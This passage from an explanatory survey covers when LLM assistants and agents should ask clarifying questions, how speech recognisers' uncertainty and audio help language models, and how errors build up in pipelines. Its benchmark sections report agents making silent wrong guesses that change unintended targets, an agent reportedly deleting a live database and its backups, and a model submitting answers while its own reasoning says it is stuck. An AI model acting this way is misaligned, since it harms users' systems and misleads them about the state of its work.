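| 95% | 0.5 (act) | 5 (ask) |
| 99.5% | 0.05 (act) | 0.5 (act) |

This is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work from 1956 and 1966. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies it to models that use software tools. Its system asks a question only if it estimates that the answer will reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its next action.

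The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time will set the alarm without asking and incur an average penalty of 2, when asking would have incurred only 1. The rule also assumes that the user's answer resolves the ambiguity. If one answer in twenty still leaves the assistant with the wrong time, the average penalty for asking rises to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. Real answers can be less helpful than that. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes simulated users who reply "Sort of, I guess", or who respond to a question about their travel dates by asking whether Japan is safe.

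The assistant can also act on its guess and announce what it did, for example by saying "Alarm set for 7 a.m." Suppose the user immediately notices and corrects nine out of ten wrong guesses, with a loss of 1 for each, and each unnoticed one has a loss of 10. The average loss from a wrong guess is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. At 80% confidence, the expected loss is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, which is less than the loss from asking a question. This works only if the user is paying attention and can undo the action.

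### Repeating a message and adding to it

Communications engineers use a form of asking called automatic repeat request, in which the receiver requests another copy of any data that fails its parity checks. The second copy provides new evidence about the message, whereas a decoder can only reinterpret the copy it has. Parashar and colleagues' system does the same for speech by asking speakers to repeat doubtful passages.

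Repeating a request helps when it was corrupted but not when it was incomplete. A user can repeat "set an alarm for seven" ten times without revealing whether they mean morning or evening, so the assistant has to ask for the missing information. If it is 80% confident in one of the two times, its uncertainty is 0.72 bits, and the word "morning" removes all of it.

Deciding when to ask is also easier for a data receiver than for a language model, because a failed check shows that something is wrong. An incomplete request is usually good English, so the model has to notice the gap itself.

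### Mis-prompt

Few people ask an assistant to check their request for mistakes. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so without being warned that a prompt may contain an error. The test mixed 14,696 faulty prompts, which GPT-4o wrote or adapted from existing collections, with correct questions from a trivia collection. GPT-4o then judged whether each response detected the error, identified it, corrected it and advised the user on how to improve the prompt.

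The 13 models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5, GLM-4 and nine open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi families. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of them.

| Model | Detection | Correct identification | Correct repair | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 43.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.8 | 53.5 | 30.2 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 22.2 | 23.6 |
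| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 43.8 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| Average of all 13 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 22.6 | 29.4 |

According to Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o scored low because it tended to answer the question directly. Its results also varied widely with the type of error.

| Error category | What it includes | Detection | Correct repair | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | spelling, grammar, punctuation | 6.5 | 13.3 | 20.2 |
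| Incomplete information | missing person, subject, place or date | 40.6 | 7.8 | 48.4 |
| Factual | wrong entity, relation or circumstance | 73.0 | 41.6 | 22.3 |
| Logical | fallacies, such as an unjustified assumption | 41.5 | 30.9 | 18.4 |

The very low score of 6.5 for language errors may not reflect a failure. A model that answers the intended question without mentioning a typo has done what most users want, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. The 7.8 for repairing incomplete prompts is also unsurprising, because a model can't know which date the user had in mind. Advice is the right response to an incomplete prompt, and GPT-4o gave it more successfully here than in any other category. The factual and logical scores are better evidence of a weakness, since an answer that accepts a false premise misleads the user.

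### How often do models ask?

Researchers studied ambiguous text well before agents that call other programs became common. *AmbigQA*, from 2020, showed that more than half of the questions in a large public collection had several plausible answers. *AmbiEnt*, from 2023, used pairs of sentences whose logical relation depends on how the reader interprets them.

Su and Cardie gave 1,000 *AmbigQA* questions to ten models, the newest of which was GPT-4.1. When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt contained only the question, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised every model's average accuracy but made clarifying questions even rarer. The gap between recognizing ambiguity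 and asking about it may be smaller than these results suggest, because many of the models also labeled clear questions as ambiguous.

Agents have more reason to ask, since a wrong assumption can waste a long piece of work. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents 500 software bug reports with details removed. The agents did not ask for the missing details unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own. Some agents also made poor use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder asked which files to change, was told, and then searched the code for them anyway.

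Newer models ask clarifying questions more readily, but how readily depends on the task. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks that agents could otherwise complete and let the agents question a simulated user. The table shows the share of 100 tool-use tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | Details removed, no questions | Details removed, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
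|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

On code repair, Sonnet asked for clarification in only 11% of attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Sonnet still completed 79% of those tasks, probably because the code often contained what the instructions left out. Agents also asked more questions when the prompt made the user seem available. In 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks, Sonnet asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as nearby and waiting to help, but 124 when it described a busy executive. Sonnet recovered less of the lost performance with the busy-executive prompt.

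#### Asking about the right things

A model can ask many questions without asking useful ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and programming tasks, each with several problems (gaps, contradictions or ambiguities) that an agent can resolve only by asking. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask. It asked about 61% of the problems, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the problems and succeeded 17.3% of the time. On the programming tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time.

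Ordinary requests are easier than these figures suggest, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks on which guessing nearly always failed, and an agent had to resolve every problem to pass. But the study shows why a model can't ask everything at the start. When Opus had only the task description and couldn't inspect the database, it raised 11% of the problems instead of 61%. In 45% of one class of failures, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

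In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, though not the strongest available in December 2026. They made the goal, context or rules of 48 tasks ambiguous or absent. An agent succeeded if it completed the intended task without breaking the original rules.

| What the instructions lacked | Completed, ambiguous / absent | Succeeded, ambiguous / absent |
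|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| A clear goal | 25.9% / 13.8% | 25.0% / 12.5% |
| Clear context | 30.4% / 21.0% | 27.8% / 19.4% |
| Clear rules | 72.3% / 77.5% | 33.7% / 0.0% |

When the rules were absent, the agents finished as many tasks as before but broke a rule every time. This is a harsh test, since nobody had told them the rules, but it shows that missing rules are harder to notice than a missing goal, because an agent can finish the task without them.

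The software that runs the model, called a harness, also affected how often agents asked questions. The average rate was 26.6% with one harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% with the other three. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but estimated the benefit of asking by assuming that an agent would have done as well after an answer as it did with full instructions. On that assumption, questions would have raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing but by only 3.2 points when the rules were missing.

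### How accurate are silent guesses?

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents act on vague instructions. It tested five combinations of model and harness on 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old copy of some code or restarting a service. When the instruction named a unique target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and 75.1% of the actions affected something the user had not meant. Vagueness about what to do mattered less, lowering the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%.

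A more capable model could not fix all of this, because a guess among several equally plausible targets will usually be wrong. A model could instead ask which target was meant, but the agents differed greatly in how often they asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in 1.7%.

The agents also largely ignored how much harm a mistake could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs when an error would have had limited effects and in 64.0% when it could have damaged a shared or live system. Under the decision rule, a higher L should make an agent ask at confidence levels where it would otherwise act.

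#### Late questions

A correct answer helps an agent less if it arrives late in a task. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at fixed points during tasks from the tool-use collection that Pu and colleagues used. Without a clear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when they learned it halfway through. With full instructions, they succeeded on 80%.

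Missing data sources were less urgent, since agents could sometimes find them on their own. But agents told about them very late succeeded less often (25%) than agents who were never told (33%). In code repair, though, learning a missing rule near the end still raised success from 56% to 68%.

In a separate test on office tasks, agents could choose when to ask for clarification. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If a request had left out the goal, those questions would usually have come too late.

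### What does training change?

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to decide when to ask a clarifying question. In one test, the model answered questions about financial tables, and some of the questions left out a detail, such as whether the user wanted the figure for 2018 or 2019. The training rewarded correct answers. It also rewarded informative clarifying questions, measured by how much the user's reply raised the probability that an unchanging copy of the model gave to the correct answer. Finally, it rewarded the model for asking when a request was ambiguous, and penalized it for not asking in those cases or for asking when the request was clear.

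Before training, when the prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked a clarifying question for 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones, so its choice of when to ask was worse than random. After training, it asked for 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Its F1 score for answers rose from 0.48 to 0.80, but not all of this gain came from asking, since ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.58 without any questions.

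Even the trained model asked many needless questions. Only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so those rates imply about 14 useful questions and 22 needless ones for every 100 requests.

Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding it for each relevant question and penalizing it for irrelevant ones. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general. The evidence is limited because each test had only 30 tasks.

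Zeng and colleagues reported the largest gains. Fine-tuning raised the average *Mis-prompt* score of Qwen2.5 32B from 43.2 to 89.6, and three examples in the prompt alone raised it to 66.4. But the faulty and correct prompts came from different sources, so a fine-tuned model could have learned to tell the sources apart by their style. A different weakness of the studies by Li and Trinh is that their simulated users already had the right answer.

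### The case for acting on a good guess

People leave things unsaid because they expect the listener to fill them in. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked about ambiguous wording, and that much of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, to keep the conversation efficient. When they did ask, it was often after they had acted, to check that they had done the right thing. An assistant that asked about every ambiguity would be slower than doing the job by hand. Pu and colleagues add that each question interrupts the user, delays the work and can reduce trust.

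Vague requests are only one reason an agent stops in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. When the agent stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

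Guessing is risky because the user may never learn that the model guessed. A clarifying question briefly interrupts the user, but a wrong assumption can stay hidden in finished work or do damage before anyone notices. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the live database and its backups. The instruction had not limited it to the test system.

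When a request to set an alarm is ambiguous, it is usually better for the assistant to say its best guess aloud than to ask a question, because the user can correct a wrong guess in a second. If an agent is about to delete a database, asking the user to confirm is well worth the few seconds it takes.

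## How much is gained by giving the model the audio or the recogniser's doubts?

Clarifying questions take up the user's time, but an assistant can often get more information without asking. In a cascade, the language model usually receives only the recogniser's top transcript. Engineers can also give it the recogniser's estimates of how likely other words were, the recording itself, which contains details that no transcript includes, or both. In experiments, this extra input has helped most when the transcript had lost something the task needed, and has sometimes made results worse when the transcript was already sufficient.

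### Hard and soft decisions

A radio receiver measures a voltage for each bit. In hard-decision decoding, it rounds every voltage to 0 or 1 first, so the decoder can't distinguish a borderline voltage from a clear one. In soft-decision decoding, the decoder also receives an estimate of each bit's reliability. According to the book *Digital Television Systems*, this often gains at least 2 dB, so a transmitter could use about 37% less power for the same error rate.

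A recogniser that outputs only its top transcript makes a hard decision about every word. Suppose a user is roasting potatoes that take 50 minutes and asks for a timer. The recipe makes "fifty" four times as likely as "fifteen", but the recogniser outputs "fifteen". The table applies the noisy-channel rule to invented numbers. In the first row, the decoder uses only the recogniser's average rate of confusing these two words, which is 5%. In the other rows, it also uses how well each word matched this recording.

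| What the decoder receives | "Fifteen" | "Fifty" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "fifteen" | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.190 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.040 | fifteen |
| "Fifteen" 52%, "fifty" 48% | 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.104 | 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384 | fifty |
| "Fifteen" 99%, "fifty" 1% | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | fifteen |

The recogniser's probabilities let the decoder change a word when two words were nearly tied and keep it when the recording was clear. Given only the word, the decoder has to treat both cases the same way. The probabilities must come from the sound alone. If the recogniser has already taken into account which word is more common, the decoder will count that evidence twice.

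### Confidence scores

The simplest way to pass on the recogniser's doubts is to attach a confidence score to each word. In the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, these scores prevented most of the damage from over-correction but added few repairs. The scores did direct the edits to the right places. On TORGO, the corrector tried to change 31% of the transcripts with below-average confidence and 5% of the others. Even among the low-confidence transcripts, it improved only 9.6% and made 5.1% worse.

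The gain is modest partly because confidence scores are poor at finding errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine recognisers on 90 English recordings. They flagged words that scored below a threshold, using the one that worked best in hindsight for each transcript. Even so, depending on the recogniser, only 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and only 36% to 64% of the errors were flagged. Google's recogniser had an average confidence of 0.94 despite a word error rate (WER) of 24%.

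People did not benefit from the scores either. Kuhn and colleagues had 36 native speakers correct German transcripts while the recordings played. They removed 47% of the errors when the program underlined nothing, 48% when it underlined about 4% of the words as doubtful, and 45% when it underlined more.

The way a program calculates confidence can hide a near tie. A common formula, which Hernandez and colleagues took as their starting point, is

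confidence = 1 − H / ln V

H is the entropy (the uncertainty) of the recogniser's probabilities, measured with natural logarithms, and V is the number of words or word pieces it can choose from. If V is 1,000 and the recogniser gives "fifteen" 52% and "fifty" 48%, H is 0.69, ln V is 6.91 and the confidence is 0.90. The score is high because the other 998 options have zero probability. Even a low score would only mark "fifteen" as doubtful, without naming "fifty" as the alternative.

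### Word confusion networks

A word confusion network lists the alternative words for each position in the sentence, with probabilities that add up to one at each position. A program builds it by lining up the word sequences in the recogniser's lattice, a graph of the sequences that the recogniser had kept as candidates.

*Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (Everson, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple way to write such a network into a prompt, with bars between competing words. One question became "how many towel|two|total|tow|tall yards did denver game|gain?" After they dropped every word with a probability below 0.3, it read "how many total yards did denver game|gain?" This format shows which words competed but not how probable each one was, so it conveys only part of the recogniser's uncertainty. It also can't show that there may have been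 no word at a given position.

Everson and colleagues tested the format on 4,800 spoken questions about short texts, with an average WER of 19.35%. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3.5 answered 43.0% of the questions exactly right when given the top transcript and 44.7% when given the filtered network. It scored 45.1% with the best candidate in the N-best list and 47.9% with the correct transcript. The network therefore made up most of the difference between the top transcript and the best candidate, but that difference was only 2.1 points. Without the example, GPT-3.5 scored lower with the network than with the top transcript, and BLOOMZ-3B, a much smaller model, did so even with the example.

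The network's extra words can help or mislead GPT-3.5. The recogniser turned "when was his article published" into "one was his article published", which GPT-3.5 answered wrongly. The network contained "one|when", and with it GPT-3.5 gave the right year. In another question, the top transcript, "what do these teachers not do?", was already correct, and GPT-3.5 answered "teach by rote". The network replaced "not" with "knocked" and "knock", and GPT-3.5 answered "knock". Above a WER of about 70%, the top transcript alone worked better, because most of the added words were wrong too.

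Alternatives can also come from several recognisers. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) aligns the transcripts of three recognisers into a network of this kind and fine-tunes a small Llama model to resolve the disagreements.

### Language-model scores during recognition

A language model can also help choose the words before the recogniser produces a transcript, as in the systems that Jelinek's group built at IBM. The language model then has access to all of the recogniser's uncertainty, but this is of little use without new knowledge to resolve it. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, tried eleven ways of reusing a recogniser's own scores and internal features to choose a better candidate transcript. None significantly lowered the WER on the harder LibriSpeech recordings.

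Novosad then used RoBERTa, the small language model that Rodrigues and Vas used for intents. RoBERTa estimated how plausible each of 128 candidates was by hiding one word piece at a time and predicting it from the rest. The program treated these estimates as the probability that each candidate was right, and chose the candidate with the fewest expected character errors. The WER fell from 5.96% to 5.42%. The same method gave significant gains in 11 of 13 tests, but not at 0 dB, where too few of the candidates were good.

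*Guiding an Automatic Speech Recognition Decoder using Large Language Models* (Cohen, Raj and Keshet, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. At each step, the language model proposes 5,000 possible next word pieces, and an acoustic model scores how well each one matches the next stretch of the recording. The program adds this score to the language model's weighted score. Every word therefore has to fit the sound, unlike in text-only correction, where the model can write any plausible word. The table shows the WER with the paper's largest acoustic model.

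| Speech | Counts of four-word sequences | Best small neural language model | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles, read aloud | 7.48% | 6.07% | 4.04% |
| TED talks | 11.03% | 8.05% | 6.81% |
| Short, simple sentences | 6.39% | 3.50% | 4.67% |

LLaMA 2 helped most with long sentences and specialised vocabulary, but it needed a reasonably good acoustic model. With one trained on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, LLaMA 2 had a WER of 32.57% on the newspaper articles, compared with 24.81% for the four-word counts. A program can also vary the weight from word to word. *Improving Contextual ASR via Multi-grained Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the language model more influence when the recogniser is uncertain.

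### Adding the audio to a corrector

*Whispering LLaMA*, by Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2023), was an early attempt to let a corrector use the recording itself. The corrector, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, received 15 candidate transcripts as text. Whisper also turned the recording into a sequence of vectors. Each layer of LLaMA had an extra attention step over these vectors, with weights copied from Whisper, and a learned factor scaled the step's output. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained only about 8 million new parameters.

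Averaged over five test sets, the WER was 13.48% with the audio and 15.39% without it. The version with audio also had more trainable parameters, and a text-only version with more of them than the first reached 14.45%, so the audio itself may account for only about one point of the improvement. On airline queries, the larger text-only version did better than the one with audio, at 1.45% against 1.77%.

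Even that one point is hard to interpret. The smallest version of Whisper produced the candidates, while a large version supplied the audio vectors, so the corrector in effect had help from a much better recogniser. Every version of the corrector did far better than the N-best oracle of 21.64%, but the scoring counted formatting differences as errors, and fine-tuning can teach a model to match the reference formatting.

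Audio can also keep a model from adding errors to correct text. In tests by Kudryavtsev and colleagues, Gemini introduced errors into far fewer of its own correct drafts when it also had the recording.

### Do speech LLMs behave like cascades?

A speech LLM is a language model that takes audio directly as input. A speech encoder converts the recording into vectors, which enter the language model in the same way as the vectors for words. This needs no transcript, so no program has to commit to a single choice for each word before the language model receives the input.

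Giving a language model the audio does not always produce better transcripts. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Speech*, trained speech LLMs and compared them with the older method of adding a language model's scores to a recogniser's. With the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the older method had a word error rate (WER) of 5.73% on speech like the training data, compared with 6.13% for the speech LLM. Speech LLMs sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, and with some settings they inserted more than 500 words into a single utterance. On a wider collection of test sets, a small speech LLM that also used the recogniser's scores did better on average, at 10.29% against 11.06%. Its gains came mostly from unfamiliar kinds of speech, such as meetings and company earnings calls.

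#### Acoustic surplus

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, asked whether speech LLMs use the audio for anything that a transcript would not provide. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer to a task. The acoustic surplus is

I(A;Y) − I(T;Y)

The information lost in transcription is how much more the audio reveals about the answer than the transcript does. The data processing inequality implies that this loss cannot be negative. It should be close to zero for finding the topic of a news story, and larger for detecting sarcasm, which depends on tone of voice.

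Billa tested the hypothesis that when the surplus is close to zero, a speech LLM and a cascade with the same language model will give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. The hypothesis needed testing because information theory doesn't guarantee it, since two programs with equally good information can use it differently.

For each of three speech LLMs, Billa built a cascade from Whisper and the language model inside that speech LLM. With different language models, the two systems might disagree only because they reason differently. On common-sense questions, the agreement between the speech LLM Ultravox and a cascade was 0.65 when the cascade used a different language model and 0.78 when both used Llama 3.1 8B.

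The table shows the agreement of two speech LLMs with their matched cascades, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Task | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Positive or negative film review (SST-2) | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in TV dialogue | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm in TV dialogue | 0.55 | 0.05 |

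With four equally common topics, a kappa of 0.93 means that Ultravox and its cascade chose the same topic for about 95% of the stories. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In 81% of those shared errors, the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model. For example, both classified a story about iTunes as business instead of technology. In another test, both systems misheard "mountie" as "Amante" and failed to connect the question with Canada.

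Qwen2-Audio is a clear exception. It agreed much less with its cascade on film reviews, although the words alone should be enough for that task. On sarcasm its agreement was near zero, but it was right only 52.8% of the time on a question with two possible answers, so the low agreement doesn't show that it used tone of voice.

#### A transcript inside the model

Billa also used a method called the logit lens to look for a transcript inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. It applies the model's output step to the vectors in earlier layers to see which word each vector is closest to. In Ultravox, almost no words from the recording appeared in the first half of the layers. By the last layer, 34% of the decoded word pieces were in the correct transcript. One passage came out as "the House of Commons in July" when the speaker had said "House of Commons on April 27th 1992". In Qwen2-Audio, the share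 peaked at 23%.

To test whether this rough text could explain Ultravox's answers, Billa gave it to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox almost perfectly (kappa 0.94), since a few words like "football" or "stocks" reveal the topic. On film reviews, the kappa was only 0.14, so Ultravox must use information about those reviews that the logit lens did not recover.

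In the erasure test, Billa trained a program to predict the first word of each recording from the model's vectors, then deleted the directions in those vectors that made this prediction possible, in nine layers at once. Accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 0.3% on all five tasks for both models. Deleting an equal number of random directions only lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics from 82.9% to 78.9%.

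Billa concludes that speech LLMs need an internal representation of text. The result supports this, but it may exaggerate the role of a transcript. Guessing would get about half the film reviews right, so the model's score of zero suggests that it had stopped producing valid answers. The deletion also continued while the model was writing, so it may have disabled the model's ability to write as well as its ability to understand the audio.

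Both models kept some information about pitch and loudness up to the last layer, but Ultravox hardly used it. When Billa deleted this information, Ultravox's accuracy at recognizing emotions fell only from 40.8% to 37.7%. The cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5 scored 51.8% on that task without access to the speaker's tone.

### Spoken commands in noise

Billa found that noise reduced a speech LLM's accuracy more than a cascade's. On clean recordings of film reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points more accurate than the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5, but with background babble at 0 dB it was 5.6 points less accurate. This is the opposite of what we would expect, because committing to a single choice for each word should do more harm when the recording is noisy.

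Choi and colleagues found the opposite with spoken commands. They compared their cascades with Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech LLM built on a language model of the same family and size. They fine-tuned both on the same written commands, without audio. The table shows the results for the 7B models on SLURP and on the household commands that Lugosch and colleagues released.

| Noise | SLURP intents, speech LLM / cascade | SLURP slot F1, speech LLM / cascade | Household commands, speech LLM / cascade |
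|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.0% / 82.0% | 65.1% / 59.8% | 99.3% / 98.3% |
| 15 dB | 81.3% / 75.8% | 60.5% / 56.1% | 97.7% / 95.5% |
| 10 dB | 74.9% / 68.0% | 54.5% / 51.1% | 95.3% / 91.9% |
| 5 dB | 59.5% / 50.7% | 42.3% / 39.6% | 87.8% / 82.9% |
| 2.5 dB | 46.7% / 38.9% | 32.6% / 31.6% | 79.1% / 74.4% |
| 0 dB | 33.3% / 26.1% | 22.4% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 60.2% |

The speech LLM did better at every noise level, but its lead on slots was small in heavy noise. With the 3B models, the two systems were about equal on slots at 10 dB and below. The speech LLM was also faster, taking 0.88 seconds per command compared with 1.11 for the other system.

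Individual errors suggest why intents benefited more than slots. At 5 dB, the speech LLM correctly lowered the heat in response to the recording that Whisper transcribed as "Feet down". Whisper also turned "Turn off the screen brightness" into "turn off this room privately". The cascade switched off a privacy mode, while the speech LLM set the brightness to zero. However, when a speaker asked for "some rap music", Whisper got every word right but the speech LLM chose rock. The speech LLM identified the kind of request and the kind of slot but lost the exact word, which a transcript preserves if the recogniser transcribes it correctly.

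#### Why the two studies disagree

The recogniser and the type of noise can't explain the difference, because both studies used the same version of Whisper and babble noise from the same collection. But Choi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni, which is newer than Qwen2-Audio, and had trained it for the task. Gemini's language model also differs from the one in the cascade Billa compared it with, so that comparison can't separate differences in reasoning from differences in hearing.

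The tasks and voices probably mattered more. Billa added noise to synthetic voices reading texts in which many words point to the same answer. At 0 dB, the cascade lost at most 4.2 points, so the transcripts still contained nearly everything the tasks needed, and adding the audio could help little. Choi and colleagues used real speakers and short commands, in which one wrong word can change the action. Their 7B cascade lost 56 points on SLURP intents. For a given task, the acoustic surplus grows as noise removes information from the transcript that the recording still contains.

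Jung and Choi also found that a speech LLM beat a cascade at every noise level on Korean questions. The largest gap was 0.112 in F1, at −10 dB. This is weak confirmation, since the two studies share researchers and a model family.

In other comparisons, the choice of recogniser can matter a great deal. In *VocalBench-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o transcripts of spoken general-knowledge questions from two recognisers. Under strong white noise, GPT-4o kept 70% of its normal accuracy with transcripts from Whisper and 9% with those from wav2vec, an older recogniser. How well a cascade copes with noise therefore depends mostly on its recogniser.

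### Disfluent speech

Liu and colleagues mainly studied disfluency, such as repeated sounds, long pauses and false starts. It is common in people with Parkinson's disease and after a stroke. They used a synthetic voice to read 2,300 questions, then added six kinds of disfluency and three kinds of background sound. They measured what share of its normal accuracy each of 22 speech LLMs kept.

The speech LLMs kept 82% on average, and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 95%. The best speech LLM, Kimi-Audio, kept 98%, but it started from an accuracy of 45.5%, compared with 60.7% for the cascade. Liu and colleagues also report a human score of 97%, which is not directly comparable because the listeners only judged whether the meaning was clear and did not answer the questions.

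The largest failures came when the speaker talked about something else, said "let's start over" and then asked the question. Fourteen of the speech LLMs kept less than 30% of their accuracy, while the other eight kept at least 87%. Access to the audio does not explain this difference. Two of the models use the same speech encoder and language model, yet one kept 22% of its accuracy and the other 95%. They differ in training, and the more robust one learned from much more data.

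Repeated sounds within words, as in "ca-ca-capital", are a better test of what the audio adds, because they can ruin a transcript. With a moderate number of them, the Whisper and GPT-4o cascade kept 69% of its accuracy, while GPT-4o-audio, OpenAI's version of the model that takes speech directly, kept 84%. With moderate white noise, however, the cascade kept 94% and GPT-4o-audio only 20%, although each of the other 21 speech LLMs kept more than 80%.

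## How do engineered pipelines stop errors from accumulating, and what does a language model change?

A voice assistant is usually a pipeline, a series of programs that each work on the previous one's output, so a mistake at any stage can spoil the result.

Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, and each succeeds 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and no stage repairs an earlier mistake, the probability that all ten succeed is

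0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the whole pipeline to succeed 95% of the time, each stage would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Real pipelines can do better or worse than this. The pipeline would succeed 95% of the time if all ten stages failed on the same inputs, but only 50% of the time if no two stages ever failed on the same input. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which divides a tax calculation among language-model agents, gives reasons for both. Errors may cluster on the same hard cases, or handoffs between agents may add failures.

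Repair changes accuracy even more. Suppose each stage spoils 5% of the correct inputs it receives but repairs 30% of the faulty ones. After ten stages, 86% of the results are right, compared with 60% without repair. Adding more stages hardly lowers that figure, because the repairs offset the new errors. In Reitich's notation, accuracy settles at c / (c + γ), here 0.30 / 0.35. A constant repair rate is optimistic, though, since the errors that survive several stages are likely to be the hardest to detect.

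### Checks, copies and votes

The simplest remedy is to check each result before the next stage uses it, as a receiver does with the parity checks of a Hamming code. Another is to do the same work more than once and compare the results. If two results differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, if two match and the third differs, the third is probably wrong.

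The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of such copies in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He showed how small errors can destroy a result. By his formula, a memory unit that has a 1% chance of flipping its content in each cycle has only a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles.

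His remedy was to run three identical machines on the same input and take the majority output. If each machine is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³

At η = 10%, exactly two machines are wrong 2.7% of the time and all three 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the part that counts the votes also reverses the result 1% of the time, the error rate rises to 3.7%.

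Tripling the parts at every step quickly becomes impossible. Von Neumann calculated that a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe. He also designed a system that carries each signal on a large bundle of wires and follows each working stage with a "restoring organ", which takes votes among the wires. If 80% of the wires are right, one round of voting raises the share to about 90%. The system has to shuffle the wires before each vote, because otherwise copies of the same error could end up in the same vote.

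The table shows how much shared errors matter. Each unit is wrong 10% of the time, and some of those errors come from a shared cause that makes all the units fail at once.

| Share of each unit's errors with a common cause | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| A tenth | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

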